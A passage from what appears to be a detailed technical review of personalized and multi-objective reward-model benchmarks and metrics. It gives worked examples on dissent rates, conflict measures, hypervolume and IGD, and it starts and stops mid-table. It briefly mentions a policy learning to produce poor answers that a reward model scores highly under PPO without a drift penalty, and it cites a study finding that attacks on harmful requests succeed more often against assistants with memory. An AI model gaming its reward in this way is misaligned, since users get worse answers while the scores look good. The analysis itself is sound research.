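| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 70.9% | 66.8% |
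| InternLM2 20B | 63.2% | 67.3% | 67.1% |
| InternLM2 7B | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 48.5% | 59.0% | 55.8% |

The highest score, 75.94%, is for a single domain, and Gemini-3-Flash averages 74.6% across all three. According to the paper's main text, Gemini-3-Flash also generated the answers, which may give it some advantage, but an appendix lists Qwen2.5-32B as the generator.

Larger models were not consistently better. InternLM2 improved greatly from 1.8 to 7 billion parameters but got worse at 20 billion. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned ordinary reward models on Chatbot Arena choices. The version based on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 71.15% in the lifestyle domain, while the 8-billion version scored 57.53%.

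Adding the user's earlier posts to the input lowered the accuracy of existing reward models. They had been trained to score an answer to a prompt, and their training included nothing like ten old posts about other problems. Ma and colleagues then trained a planner to predict the user's criteria, as Salemi and Zamani had done, and gave the reward models those criteria instead of the posts. Accuracy recovered and was often higher than without the posts or the criteria.

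They interpret this as evidence that the profile contains useful information that reward models can't extract on their own. That may be right, but the planner also learned from thousands of questions what people who ask a given kind of question tend to want. The experiment didn't include a planner that saw only the question, which might have helped almost as much.

Fine-tuning models to take a profile as input gave mixed results. Across five methods and three domains, the profile raised accuracy in 12 of 15 cases with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but in only 5 of 15 with the 3-billion-parameter one. The larger model's gains were mostly in methods that started from lower scores than the best 3-billion-parameter models.

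### Above 50% without knowing the user

If the two answers differed only in how well they suited the user's taste, a model that knew nothing about the user should score about 50%. Most tested models scored between 60% and 75%. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between personal criteria and general good sense. In the PhD example, they say, the advice to talk to one's supervisor also follows standard professional etiquette.

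In that example, anyone could pick the better answer without knowing who asked, because the student asked whether to tell the supervisor and the rejected answer never mentions the supervisor. The criteria come from the asker's explanation of the question, so an answer written to avoid them may well avoid the question too.

A model can also get better at this benchmark without learning about any user. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) uses it as one of several general tests. The evaluator is a language model that is given only the prompt and the responses, and writes a list of yes-or-no criteria for each set of responses. With Qwen3-8B as the evaluator, accuracy rose from 53.7% to 73.3% after training that used general quality rankings and no data about individual users. The higher figure exceeds the average accuracy of every model in Ma and colleagues' test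 except Gemini-3-Flash.

Ma and colleagues checked whether writing style alone could predict the chosen answers. They trained two simple classifiers on part of the benchmark and tested them on the rest. One used only the frequency of common words such as "the" and "of", and the other used only features such as length and punctuation. The classifiers were right 61% to 65% of the time. Ma and colleagues consider this too low for style to be a reliable shortcut, but it's well above 50% and close to the scores of several reward models.

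A second test is more reassuring. When a language model paraphrased every answer, the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points. This suggests that the models respond mainly to content, since paraphrasing would have removed many stylistic cues. The test can't rule out that they respond to differences in general quality, because a paraphrase of a less helpful answer is still less helpful. The accuracies before paraphrasing also don't match the main results. For example, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scores 62.0% in this test but averages 68.5% in the main one.

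Finally, Ma and colleagues gave Gemini-3-Flash the true criteria, and its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. They argue that the gap of more than 20 points between this and the ordinary scores represents truly personal preferences. The result shows that the labels follow the criteria. But those criteria were instructions for writing the answers, and some may be impossible to guess from a user's earlier posts. For example, a person's past questions about music may not help a model predict what they want from an answer about a problem with a supervisor. Nobody knows how much of the gap a model could close even if it made perfect use of the profiles.

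### Users who never oppose each other

Each user in Personalized RewardBench has one question, and each pair of answers belongs to one user, so no two users prefer opposite answers in the same pair. In principle, a reward model that ignored users could score 100% by guessing what the person behind each question wants. In P-Soups, a friendly answer is right for one user and wrong for another, so no single set of scores can satisfy both.

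The benchmark therefore tests whether a model recognizes unstated needs in a question, which is valuable but different from knowing that a particular person wants something most people asking the same question do not. To test that knowledge, a benchmark would need two people who ask the same question for different reasons, with the correct answer depending on who is asking.

In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) offer another way to test whether knowing the user matters. Their reward model has one part that all users share and a small adjustment for each user. They predict a person's choices once with that person's adjustment and once with the adjustment of someone chosen at random. If the model has learned about individuals, the first prediction should be more accurate.

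The first test used 60 simulated users who all judged the same responses. Users disagreed about which response was better in 37% of the distinct pairs. On average, a user's own adjustment predicted their choices better than another user's adjustment did, by 40 percentage points. On PRISM and on 200 annotators from Community Alignment, using the user's own adjustment had about zero advantage. For new users, learning an adjustment from five choices made predictions 1.2 points worse than using the shared part of the model alone.

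The people in those datasets may still want different things. Eldagla and colleagues' model can only combine features that an existing reward model already computes, and it might miss preferences that are weak or that those features don't capture. The small amount of data per person wasn't the only obstacle. When they added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method can find a strong preference from that little data. Their result on the original data also fits the one from PersonalRewardBench, where the fine-tuned reward model gained almost nothing from personas.

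### Do higher scores lead to better answers?

Developers use reward models to improve a language model's answers, so Ma and colleagues checked whether accuracy on their benchmark predicts how well a reward model improves those answers. They used six reward models and a very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B.

In best-of-16 sampling, the language model writes 16 answers to a question and the reward model picks one. In the other test, Ma and colleagues trained the language model to earn higher rewards using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Both tests used the benchmark's questions, and Qwen2.5-32B scored the final answers from 0 to 1 against the personal criteria. The table shows each model's average score across the three domains, with its rank in brackets.

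| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% (1) | 0.226 (1) | 0.333 (1) |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% (2) | 0.187 (5) | 0.142 (4) |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% (3) | 0.190 (3) | 0.165 (3) |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% (4) | 0.190 (4) | 0.093 (5) |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% (5) | 0.179 (6) | 0.077 (6) |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% (6) | 0.219 (2) | 0.329 (2) |

Ma and colleagues compare the rankings with several measures. Spearman's correlation uses the difference d between a model's two ranks. For n models, it is

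ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

A ρ of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no overall relationship. For best-of-16, the rank differences are 0, 2 − 5 = −3, 0, 0, −1 and 4. Their squares add up to 26, so ρ = 1 − 156/210 ≈ 0.26. For PPO, ρ is 0.37.

Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) rewards a ranking mostly for putting the best models first. The best model in the downstream test gets 63 points, and the next five get 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1. Ma and colleagues list the models in benchmark order, divide each one's points by log₂(position + 1), and add up the results. They then divide this sum by the sum for a perfect order. The NDCG is 0.92 for best-of-16 and 0.93 for PPO.

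These values look much better than the correlations almost entirely because InternLM2 7B ranks first everywhere. When the top model is right, even the worst order of the other five gives an NDCG of 0.90. A random order of all six models averages 0.70 and has a one in six chance of putting the right model first.

The correlations are weak evidence too. If the six models were ranked at random, the correlation would reach 0.26 about one time in three and 0.37 about one time in four. It would have to reach about 0.83 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

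Ma and colleagues reply that each accuracy rests on roughly 1,000 pairs per domain and is precise to within about 3 points. That precision doesn't add models to the comparison, and it still leaves the 1B and 3B Skywork models too close to rank with confidence. The correlations also depend heavily on one model. InternLM2 1.8B came last on the benchmark but second in both downstream tests, and without it the correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90. There is no good reason to leave it out, though, since a developer who relied on the benchmark would have rejected one of the two most useful reward models.

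The two parts of PersonalRewardBench did worse on the same measures, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.14 and NDCGs between 0.66 and 0.70, about what a random order would give. But the comparison favors Personalized RewardBench, because the downstream tests use its questions and criteria.

The PPO results were also erratic. Before training, the language model scored between 0.12 and 0.15 in the three domains. After training with the 8B Skywork model, it scored 0.36 in lifestyle but only 0.04 in arts and 0.02 in society. Ma and colleagues turned off the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, which makes it easier for the model to learn to give poor answers that the reward model scores highly. The PPO ranking may therefore depend partly on which training runs went wrong.

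All the downstream scores depend on the Qwen2.5-32B judge. Ma and colleagues report that its choices matched their human raters' on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs. Those pairs are unusually easy to judge because one answer follows the criteria and the other avoids them. When Salemi and Zamani used the same model to compare ordinary answers from two systems, its choices matched people's 73% of the time.

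## How much the preferences in a dataset conflict

Information about the user can improve a reward model only if users disagree, and preference weights matter only if the objectives favor different responses. Researchers can measure both kinds of conflict before testing any method. They measure disagreement between users by counting how often people choose differently on the same pair of responses, and conflict between objectives by counting how often two sets of scores or labels put the same responses in opposite orders.

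### Dissent among users

Dong and colleagues report the share of pairs on which at least one user disagrees with the majority and the share on which at least 30% of users do. They also calculate each user's majority-vote accuracy, which is how often the majority's choice matches the user's own.

Suppose ten users judge the same three pairs of responses and split 10–0, 8–2 and 6–4. At least one user disagrees with the majority on two thirds of the pairs. At least 30% of users disagree with the majority on one third of the pairs, since only the 6–4 split is that close. The majority's choices match 24 of the 30 individual labels, or 80%.

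The same average can result from different patterns of disagreement. If the two people who dissent on the 8–2 pair also dissent on the 6–4 pair, the majority vote matches their preferences on only one pair in three. If different people dissent each time, everyone's accuracy is at least two thirds. Dong and colleagues call anyone whose accuracy is below 50% a minority user.

| Dataset | Users | Any dissent | At least 30% dissent | Majority-vote accuracy |
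|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-Soups | 6 | 100% | 98% | 0.51–0.59 |
| TL;DR | 5 | 49% | 27% | 0.81–0.87 |
| PersonalLLM | 8 | 87% | 16% | 0.33–0.93 |

P-Soups has the most conflict, as expected from its opposing instructions. Its six users split 4–2 or 3–3 on 98% of pairs. If they chose at random, they would do so on only 78%, so noise alone can't explain the conflict. All six users are outvoted about equally often, so none of them stands out as a minority user.

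In PersonalLLM, one user matches the majority on only 33% of pairs. Its dissent on the other 67% accounts for most of the 87% of pairs in the table that have any dissent. Without this user, that share could be as low as 20%. The user is one of eight reward models rather than a person, so its choices may reflect a quirk in its training more than a minority taste.

Reaching the 30% threshold takes two dissenters among five or six users, but three among eight. If each user independently dissented from the usual view on 20% of pairs, then with five users, 67% of pairs would have some dissent and 26% would reach the threshold. With eight users, the figures would be 83% and 20%. PersonalLLM differs from TL;DR in the same direction, so the number of users may explain part of the difference.

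The chance that two randomly chosen users disagree is easier to compare across datasets. If every user judged every pair, Dong and colleagues' figures imply that this chance is about 25% for TL;DR, 26% to 40% for PersonalLLM and 53% to 59% for P-Soups. By this measure, users may disagree about as often in TL;DR as in PersonalLLM.

None of these figures takes into account how strongly people feel. Two users who lean 60–40 in opposite directions can produce the same pair of labels as two who are certain. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) measures the strength of a simulated user's preference from P, the probability of choosing one option over the other:

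strength = P ln(2P) + (1 − P) ln(2(1 − P)).

The result is 0 for a user with no preference, 0.02 at P = 0.6, 0.37 at P = 0.9 and 0.69 for a user who is certain.

The same paper breaks down the variation in simulated users' scores by source. In one group of users, differences between user profiles accounted for 32% of the variance, and changes from question to question within a session accounted for 48%. Part of that 48% came from a judge whose answers changed with the order of the options. A simple dissent rate combines all of these sources.

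### Does more dissent mean more to gain?

Dong and colleagues tested eight approaches on the three datasets. Two of the approaches use no information about the user. The table shows each approach's accuracy with the largest training sets.

| Approach | What it does | PersonalLLM | TL;DR | P-Soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | Scores responses without further training | 62% | 65% | 51% |
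| Pooled model | Learns from everyone's labels together | 74% | 64% | 49% |
| User ID | Adds the user's ID to the prompt of a shared model | 72% | 61% | 50% |
| Individual models | Trains one reward model per user | 86% | 62% | 80% |
| Personalized RM | Learns shared preferences and a separate vector for each user | 88% | 68% | 86% |
| Variational Preference Learning (VPL) | Infers a hidden description of the user from their choices | 74% | 64% | 62% |
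| Group Preference Optimization (GPO) | Trains a small network to predict choices from a few examples | 81% | 59% | 51% |
| Retrieval | Shows a language model the user's choices on the three most similar prompts | 51% | 49% | 48% |

The "36%" gap in their abstract matches the difference on P-Soups between Personalized RM (86%) and a shared model with user IDs (50%). Preferences in P-Soups conflict so much that knowing which user is asking is essential, but several methods that receive this information still do no better than guessing.

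On TL;DR, Personalized RM beats the pooled model by only 4 percentage points, partly because the annotators mostly agree. A majority vote would match about 85% of their labels, and if they reported their true preferences 90% of the time, even perfect personalization could add only about 5 points over that.

But the pooled model is right on 64% of pairs, while a majority vote would be right on 85%, so the model often fails to predict even what most annotators prefer. A better general model could therefore improve accuracy on TL;DR much more than personalization does.

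The amount of data also affects the ranking. On P-Soups, Personalized RM benefited from learning from other users only once there was enough data to tell them apart. With 1,000 training pairs, Personalized RM was 55% accurate and individual models were 74% accurate. With 10,000 pairs, Personalized RM reached 83% and individual models 79%.

### The minority user and the new user

Average accuracy can rise while a minority user benefits little. These are the results for PersonalLLM's minority user and the average for all eight users in the same test.

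| Approach | Average of eight users | Minority user |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 72% | 35% |
| Individual models | 81% | 71% |
| Personalized RM | 84% | 57% |
| GPO | 72% | 81% |

The pooled model is only 35% accurate for the minority user, which is worse than chance. Personalized RM has the best average accuracy but does worse for this user than an individual model, probably because it learns partly from users with opposite tastes. GPO is the most accurate for the minority user, but it falls below 50% for two others. VPL's results match the pooled model's to two decimal places for all eight users. Either VPL learned almost nothing about individuals in this test or someone copied the wrong row into the table.

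New users may have too little data to train a model for each of them. Dong and colleagues tried 30, 100 and 300 preference pairs per new user on PersonalLLM. A pooled model scored 74% without using any of those pairs. The model of the most similar existing user scored 73% to 75%, and the pooled model scored 71% to 73% after fine-tuning on the new user's pairs.

GPO reached 83% with 30 pairs and 85% with 100, equal to individual models trained on the full data. However, the new users were simulated, and their choices were perfectly consistent. GPO also scored only 51% on P-Soups, so its success may depend on new users resembling those in its training data.

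### Newer models and real users

Dong and colleagues' February 2025 study used Llama 2 7B, a model released in July 2023. They suggest that retrieval performed poorly because a model of that size could not pick up subtle preferences from examples in its prompt. Later work supports this explanation. Ryan and colleagues used the much larger Llama 3.3 70B as a judge, and giving it a persona and examples of past choices improved its accuracy.

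Even with a newer base model, GPO and VPL scored below Ryan and colleagues' fine-tuned reward model on data from real users, as did one other personalized method. *EpiPersona* (2026) also reports that VPL's performance is sensitive to context and model size.

The 30-pair result contrasts most sharply with Eldagla and colleagues' finding that individual adjustments did not help Community Alignment annotators. They used a newer base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and had a median of 225 pairs per annotator. Even the 141 annotators with at least 200 pairs gained nothing, nor did new users with adjustments learned from as many as 50 pairs.

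The simulated users often wanted opposite things, which produced a pattern much like the one in P-Soups. In one test, the best single set of preferences shared by everyone was 52% accurate, compared with 91% for individual sets.

The published accuracies of LoRe, a 2025 method that gives each user a different mixture of shared reward functions, also need rechecking. Eldagla and colleagues couldn't reproduce these numbers when comparing their own method with LoRe, and LoRe's developers told them that a bug in the released data preparation had affected the original results.

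*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) tests the effect of disagreement more directly by varying it among simulated raters. The shared model's performance declined more than the personalized model's, and the gap widened as the raters approached an even split. This supports the main pattern that Dong and colleagues found, though again with simulated users.

### The loss of general ability

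Fitting a reward model to particular users could make it worse at judging answers in general, a loss Dong and colleagues call the "personalization tax". They took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning, fine-tuned it on each dataset, and measured the loss with RewardBench, a 2024 collection of preference pairs in which one response is supposed to be better regardless of who is asking. These are the results for P-Soups.

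| Model | Safety | Reasoning | Chat | Hard chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 92% | 84% | 96% | 60% |
| Individual models | 82% | 77% | 76% | 58% |
| Pooled model | 70% | 58% | 65% | 49% |

Dong and colleagues say that personalization can reduce safety and reasoning performance by up to 20%. In this table, the individual models lose 10 points on safety and 7 on reasoning, and their 20-point loss is on chat. The pooled model, which isn't personalized, loses more than twice as much on safety and more than three times as much on reasoning.

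The name "personalization tax" is therefore misleading for these results. The loss of general ability seems to come from fine-tuning on P-Soups, and giving each user a separate model reduces it. The pooled model is trained on contradictory labels and stays at about 50% on P-Soups, so it loses general ability without learning the new task. On TL;DR, where dissent is low, the individual models lose nothing on any of the four tests.

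Later studies of personalized language models, rather than reward models, have found drawbacks that do seem to come from the personal information itself. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) compared assistants that remember their users with the same models without memory. In most categories of harmful request, attacks succeeded more often against the assistants with memory, even when the memories were innocent. Safety dropped more in systems that stored detailed episodes than in Mem0, which stores more abstract summaries.

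*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding an unrelated user profile harmed factual grounding and reasoning. Larger open models were less affected, with resistance scores rising from 46.8% for Qwen3-4B to 60.0% for Qwen3-32B. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) describes a related failure in which information about the user distorts factual answers. It attributes this to the model mixing personal signals with factual knowledge in its internal representations.

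Personalization doesn't always cause these losses. *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization* (2025) makes small, targeted changes to a model's parameters to store a user's preferences. Scores on two tests of general knowledge, a set of maths problems and a test of semantic reasoning stayed largely the same. Whether personalization causes such losses therefore depends heavily on how developers do it and which abilities they check afterwards.

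### How often two objectives disagree

The simplest measure of conflict between objectives is the conflict rate, the share of pairs on which the labels for two objectives favor different responses. Excluding ties, Tsoi and Dönmez found that helpfulness in HelpSteer conflicts with coherence on 7% of pairs and with complexity on 20%. The rate for concision is much higher, at 77%, but it comes from reversing the verbosity rating.

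*Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts a conflict whenever any two objectives disagree. It reports a conflict rate of 54% for BeaverTails, which has two objectives. For HelpSteer, the rate rises from 12% with three objectives to 16% with four and 18% with all five. Adding objectives can raise the rate on a fixed set of pairs but cannot lower it, because new labels can add disagreements but not remove them.

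Their 18% conflict rate for all five HelpSteer objectives is lower than the 20% that Tsoi and Dönmez found for helpfulness and complexity alone. The two figures can't both describe the same pairs, so the two teams must have prepared the data differently. Ties are common because HelpSteer's ratings are coarse, and how they are treated can change the rate considerably.

Lee and colleagues measure conflict between reward models instead of between labels. They generate responses with a model that hasn't yet been trained on either objective, score each response with both reward models, and count how often the two reward models rank a pair of responses in the same order. If the scores were independent, this rank agreement would be 50%. They also use Spearman's correlation as a second measure.

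| Prompts | Objectives | Rank agreement | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.0% | −0.65 |
| BeaverTails | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.1% | −0.66 |
| BeaverTails | Humor and helpfulness | 35.6% | −0.43 |
| HH-RLHF | Humor and helpfulness | 38.3% | −0.35 |
| TL;DR | Summary quality and faithfulness | 43.6% | −0.19 |

Lee and colleagues' harmlessness and helpfulness scorers disagree on 74% of response pairs from BeaverTails prompts, while Li and colleagues found conflict in 54% of pairs using the dataset's own labels. The two studies used different responses, and Lee and colleagues' scorers were trained on HH-RLHF. A harmlessness scorer that favors refusals would also add to the conflict. The level of conflict depends on the responses and scorers as much as on the prompts.

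### When the front shrinks to a point

The trade-off between two objectives is strongest when their scores are opposed; if the scores are unrelated, some responses will still do well on both. Suppose a model writes 100 summaries of a post, and their scores for quality and faithfulness are independent. Of the ten best summaries for quality, about five will be above average for faithfulness and about one will be among the ten most faithful. Training can move the model toward summaries that do well on both, whatever the preference weights.

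If the scores for helpfulness and harmlessness are strongly opposed, the ten most helpful answers will mostly be among the least harmless. The model then has to give up some of one to gain more of the other, and the best answer depends on how the two are weighted. A much smaller trade-off remains even when scores are independent, since the highest-quality summary is seldom also the most faithful.

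Lee and colleagues found an extreme case when they replaced the usual summary scorer with another reward model, based on the language model DeBERTa. The new scorer's rank agreement with the faithfulness scorer was 43.8%. The method they were testing produced nearly identical summaries whatever the weights, so the front shrank to a single point. Training a separate model for each set of weights spread the results only slightly.

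Near-independence can't fully explain this collapse, because the usual summary scorer has almost the same agreement with faithfulness (43.6%) and its front did not collapse. Rank agreement measures how often two scores disagree but not by how much, and only on responses the starting model generates. Two scorers may therefore agree equally often with a third but reward very different changes during training.

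### Hummer's conflict measure

In *Hummer*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) measure conflict by its effect on training. To compute their metric, Alignment Dimension Conflict (ADC), they start with one reward model trained on all of a dataset's objectives. They make a copy for each objective, train each copy further on that objective alone, and measure how much accuracy the copy loses on the other objectives.

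Let uₛ be the original model's accuracy on objective s, and uᵢₛ its accuracy after extra training on objective i. With n objectives,

ADC = (1/n) Σᵢ [ (1/(n − 1)) Σₛ≠ᵢ min(uᵢₛ − uₛ, 0)² ].

The minimum counts only losses, so a gain on one objective can't cancel a loss on another. Squaring gives large losses extra weight. For example, if extra training on helpfulness lowers accuracy on harmlessness by 10 percentage points, and extra training on harmlessness lowers accuracy on helpfulness by 8, the ADC is (100 + 64)/2 = 82.

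That is close to the 85.0 that Wu and colleagues report for HH-RLHF. UltraFeedback scores 67.2. Their dataset, Hummer, scores 14.4 with ordinary training and 11.0 when training samples more often from objectives where the model is weak. They describe the conflict in existing datasets as 8 to 10 times higher, but the ADC squares losses, which exaggerates the difference. A typical loss is the square root of the ADC, or about 9 points for HH-RLHF and 3 or 4 for Hummer.

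To build Hummer, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 label 400 UltraFeedback pairs, which produced 37 possible objectives. GPT-4 then reduced these to six: accuracy, conciseness, depth, empathy, tone and specificity. It scored every pair on all six, and the researchers assigned each pair to the objective on which its two responses differed most.

This procedure keeps only one objective's label for each pair, so two labels cannot conflict on the same pair. The objectives themselves may still conflict. For instance, conciseness and depth often call for answers of different lengths. A low ADC shows that training on one part of the data does little harm to performance on the rest, but a single answer may still be unable to satisfy all six objectives.

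The measure can also include changes unrelated to conflict, such as a model forgetting one task while training on another. Random variation also raises the score, because the formula counts losses but ignores gains. Even with no conflict, if accuracy changed at random with a standard deviation of 5 points, the ADC would average 12.5, close to Hummer's score.

ADC may be more useful for predicting side effects of training than for comparing how much objectives conflict. UltraFeedback's ADC is nearly as high as HH-RLHF's, but Tsoi and Dönmez found that helpfulness conflicts with its other three objectives on only 16% to 19% of pairs. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, an HH-RLHF reward model scored a harmful response higher than a safe one in 46.2% of cases. Extra training on helpfulness raised this rate by 6.2 points, and extra training on harmlessness lowered it by 22.5 points.

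### Should a dataset contain conflicts?

Wu and colleagues treat conflict as a defect in training data. Li and colleagues found some support for this view when they trained models on datasets of equal size in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of preference pairs had conflicting labels. They used methods that learn directly from the pairs, and results on both objectives worsened as the share of conflicts rose. At 90%, one method's Pareto front was close to the model's performance before this training.

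If the label for one objective favors response A and the label for the other favors B, weighting the objectives equally pushes the model toward both responses equally, so it learns little from the pair. Li and colleagues avoid this by having the model write a third response that beats both originals on both objectives.

But in their experiment, having fewer conflicting pairs also narrowed the range of results as the weights changed, so users had less control over the trade-off. A dataset without conflicts may help produce a good general model but be a poor choice for testing whether a model can follow different weights.

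Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* that conflicting pairs can also be valuable for training. Their method chooses which pairs to label, and for which objective, by estimating how much each label would change the model. It doesn't exclude conflicting pairs, and they found that removing them indiscriminately could worsen results. With 1,800 labels, the method raised Qwen3.5-9B's average reward on PKU-SafeRLHF to 10.7, compared with 9.4 for labels chosen at random. On UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, the gains were very small.

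Tsoi and Dönmez tested whether conflict measured in advance predicts what happens in training. They measured conflict with the conflict rate and with the correlation between two objectives' scores on the starting model's answers. On HelpSteer, the predictions mostly held. Helpfulness improved together with correctness and with coherence at every weight they tried, but in their main experiment it never improved together with concision.

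On UltraFeedback, training lowered the score for the second objective at every weight, even though low conflict rates and correlations of 0.81 to 0.88 had suggested that the objectives would improve together. The trained models had begun to write long, repetitive answers, averaging about 970 words for some models. Tsoi and Dönmez then generated new answers from the same models with limits on repetition. These answers were less than half as long, and the scores for both objectives rose by 0.10 to 0.15, so much of the apparent conflict had come from how the models generated their answers.

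## Scoring trade-offs and balance across objectives

When researchers test a method at several preference weights, they get a set of outcomes instead of one score. Several metrics reduce this set to a single number, but they can rank methods differently even in a simple case. Suppose two models answer the same prompts with 0%, 50% and 100% of the weight on objective A and the rest on objective B. The table shows each model's average scores, with the score for A first.

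| Weight on A | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.2, 0.9) | (0.7, 0.7) |
| 0.5 | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.7, 0.7) |
| 1 | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.7, 0.7) |

Model P's results change with the weights a user gives to objectives A and B. Model Q gives the same result whatever the weights, but that result scores higher on both objectives than P's result when the two are weighted equally. P is therefore better for a user who cares only about A or only about B, while Q is better for a user who wants an even balance.

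### Hypervolume and its reference point

Each outcome covers the rectangle between itself and a chosen reference point. Hypervolume is the total area that these rectangles cover, counting any overlap once. For two objectives,

HV = Σᵢ (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁)(bᵢ − b₀),

where (a₀, b₀) is the reference point and the outcomes on the front run from the lowest score on A to the highest. With three objectives, the rectangles become boxes and the area becomes a volume.

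With the reference point at (0, 0), P covers an area of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48, and Q covers 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. With the reference point at (−0.5, −0.5), P covers 1.63 and Q covers 1.44. P's highest score on each objective is 0.9, which is 0.2 above Q's. Lowering the reference point lengthens the strip of area that P gains from this difference, so a distant reference point favors extreme outcomes. P overtakes Q once the reference point falls below about −0.025 on both objectives.

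Researchers often set the reference point from their own results. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, use the worst score on each objective across all their experiments. For P and Q, that would be (0.2, 0.2), and Q would score 0.25 and P 0.16 because P's two extreme outcomes would cover no area. Lee and colleagues subtract a tenth of each objective's score range from its worst score. This gives (0.13, 0.13), and Q scores 0.32 and P 0.26.

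Under either rule, the reference point depends on which methods are in the comparison. If researchers add a third model that scores (0, 0) at every setting, Lee and colleagues' rule gives (−0.09, −0.09), and P, which had ranked below Q, now beats it by 0.65 to 0.62.

Hypervolume also doesn't depend on which users get which outcome. If P gave its (0.9, 0.2) answers to people who care only about B, and its (0.2, 0.9) answers to people who care only about A, its hypervolume would stay the same.

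With a fixed reference point, testing more settings can raise hypervolume but never lower it. Without its middle outcome, P would have a hypervolume of 0.32 relative to (0, 0) instead of 0.48. This matters for a comparison in *Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab and colleagues, 2026), which uses an evolutionary search to find good ways of merging specialist models. On the paper's two-objective task, the search keeps up to 20 solutions, while the competing methods produce outcomes at 11 weights. If all 20 solutions count toward hypervolume, the method has nearly twice as many chances to extend its front. The search also keeps the solutions that add the most hypervolume, so a high score on this metric is partly to be expected.

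### Distance to the best known front

Inverted generational distance (IGD) measures how well a method's outcomes cover a reference front R. For each point v on R, it takes the distance to the method's nearest outcome y, and then averages those distances:

IGD = (1/|R|) Σᵥ minᵧ ‖v − y‖.

Lower scores are better. Nobody knows the true Pareto front for a language model, so Tan and colleagues approximate it by pooling the outcomes of all the methods they compare and keeping those that no other outcome dominates.

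For P and Q, this leaves P's two extreme outcomes and Q's (0.7, 0.7), which dominates P's (0.6, 0.6). P contains two of these three points and is 0.14 from the third, so its average distance is 0.05. Q contains one and is 0.54 from each of the other two, so its average is 0.36. P therefore scores much better on IGD.

A third method can reverse this result too. Suppose its eleven outcomes are evenly spaced between (0.72, 0.76) and (0.76, 0.72). The reference front then has 13 points, 11 of them close to Q's outcome. P's distance rises to 0.17 and Q's falls to 0.13, although neither model has changed. IGD now mostly measures performance near an even balance, because the third method's outcomes lie there.

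### Scores at the user's own weights

The preference-weighted score, unlike hypervolume and IGD, uses the weights that produced each outcome. At each setting w, the score s(w) is the sum of the model's average scores at that setting, weighted by w.

Lee and colleagues report the average s(w) over all the weights they test, which they call the inner product. They also report the minimum weighted score, which is the lowest s(w), and the preference gap, which is the highest s(w) minus the lowest.

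| Model | s at weight 0 | s at weight 0.5 | s at weight 1 | Average | Minimum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Q | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

P has the higher average, but Q has the higher minimum and the smaller gap, even though it ignores the user. Lee and colleagues warn that a small gap can result from this, and they read the gap together with the minimum and the front. In this example the minimum would not reveal the problem, but a plot of the front would, because all of Q's outcomes fall on one point. If P swapped its outputs for users at the two extremes, its average would drop from 0.8 to 0.33, so the average also detects the mistake that hypervolume missed.

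A minimum score is worth reporting because an average can hide harm to users with unusual weights. Suppose a change in training raises the weighted score by 0.1 for 90% of users and lowers it by 0.1 for the other 10%, who already had the lowest scores. The average rises by 0.08 while the minimum falls by 0.1. Lee and colleagues prove a general version of this result and use it to argue for training on the weights for which a model performs worst.

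A gap can also exist without any failure by the model. If the best achievable outcomes lie on a quarter circle from (0, 1) to (1, 0), a perfect model would score 1 when all the weight is on one objective but only 0.71 at equal weights, because no achievable outcome scores higher on both. The gap of 0.29 would come from the trade-off between the objectives.

The minimum and the gap have another weakness when the scores come from reward models, whose zero point is usually arbitrary. Adding 1 to every score on A doesn't change the answers, but P's three weighted scores become 0.9, 1.1 and 1.9, and Q's become 0.7, 1.2 and 1.7. P now has the higher minimum, and both gaps are 1.0. P's average is still higher by 0.1, because the change raises both averages equally.

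The average instead depends on which weights the researchers test. If they test the two extremes and five settings close to equal weights, and P gives its (0.6, 0.6) answers at all five, P's average falls to 0.69, just below Q's. The tested weights vary between papers. Lee and colleagues use the usual eleven settings, while Tan and colleagues use six between 0.1 and 0.9.

### Five methods on four metrics

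Lee and colleagues compared five ways of adapting Llama 2 7B to a user's weights:

- Rewarded Soups trains one model per objective and averages their parameters in proportion to the weights.
- Bone Soups also averages parameters, but it trains the starting models on mixtures of objectives.
- Rewards-in-Context (RiC) fine-tunes one model on responses labeled with their scores, and the prompt then asks for particular scores.
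- Panacea builds the weights into a small set of added parameters.
- MAESTRO, their own method, puts the weights in the prompt and trains more often on those that the model currently serves worst.

These are the results for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, averaged over five random seeds. Higher is better except for the gap.

| Method | Hypervolume | Weighted score | Minimum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
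| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 2.03 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 1.12 | 0.41 | 2.00 |
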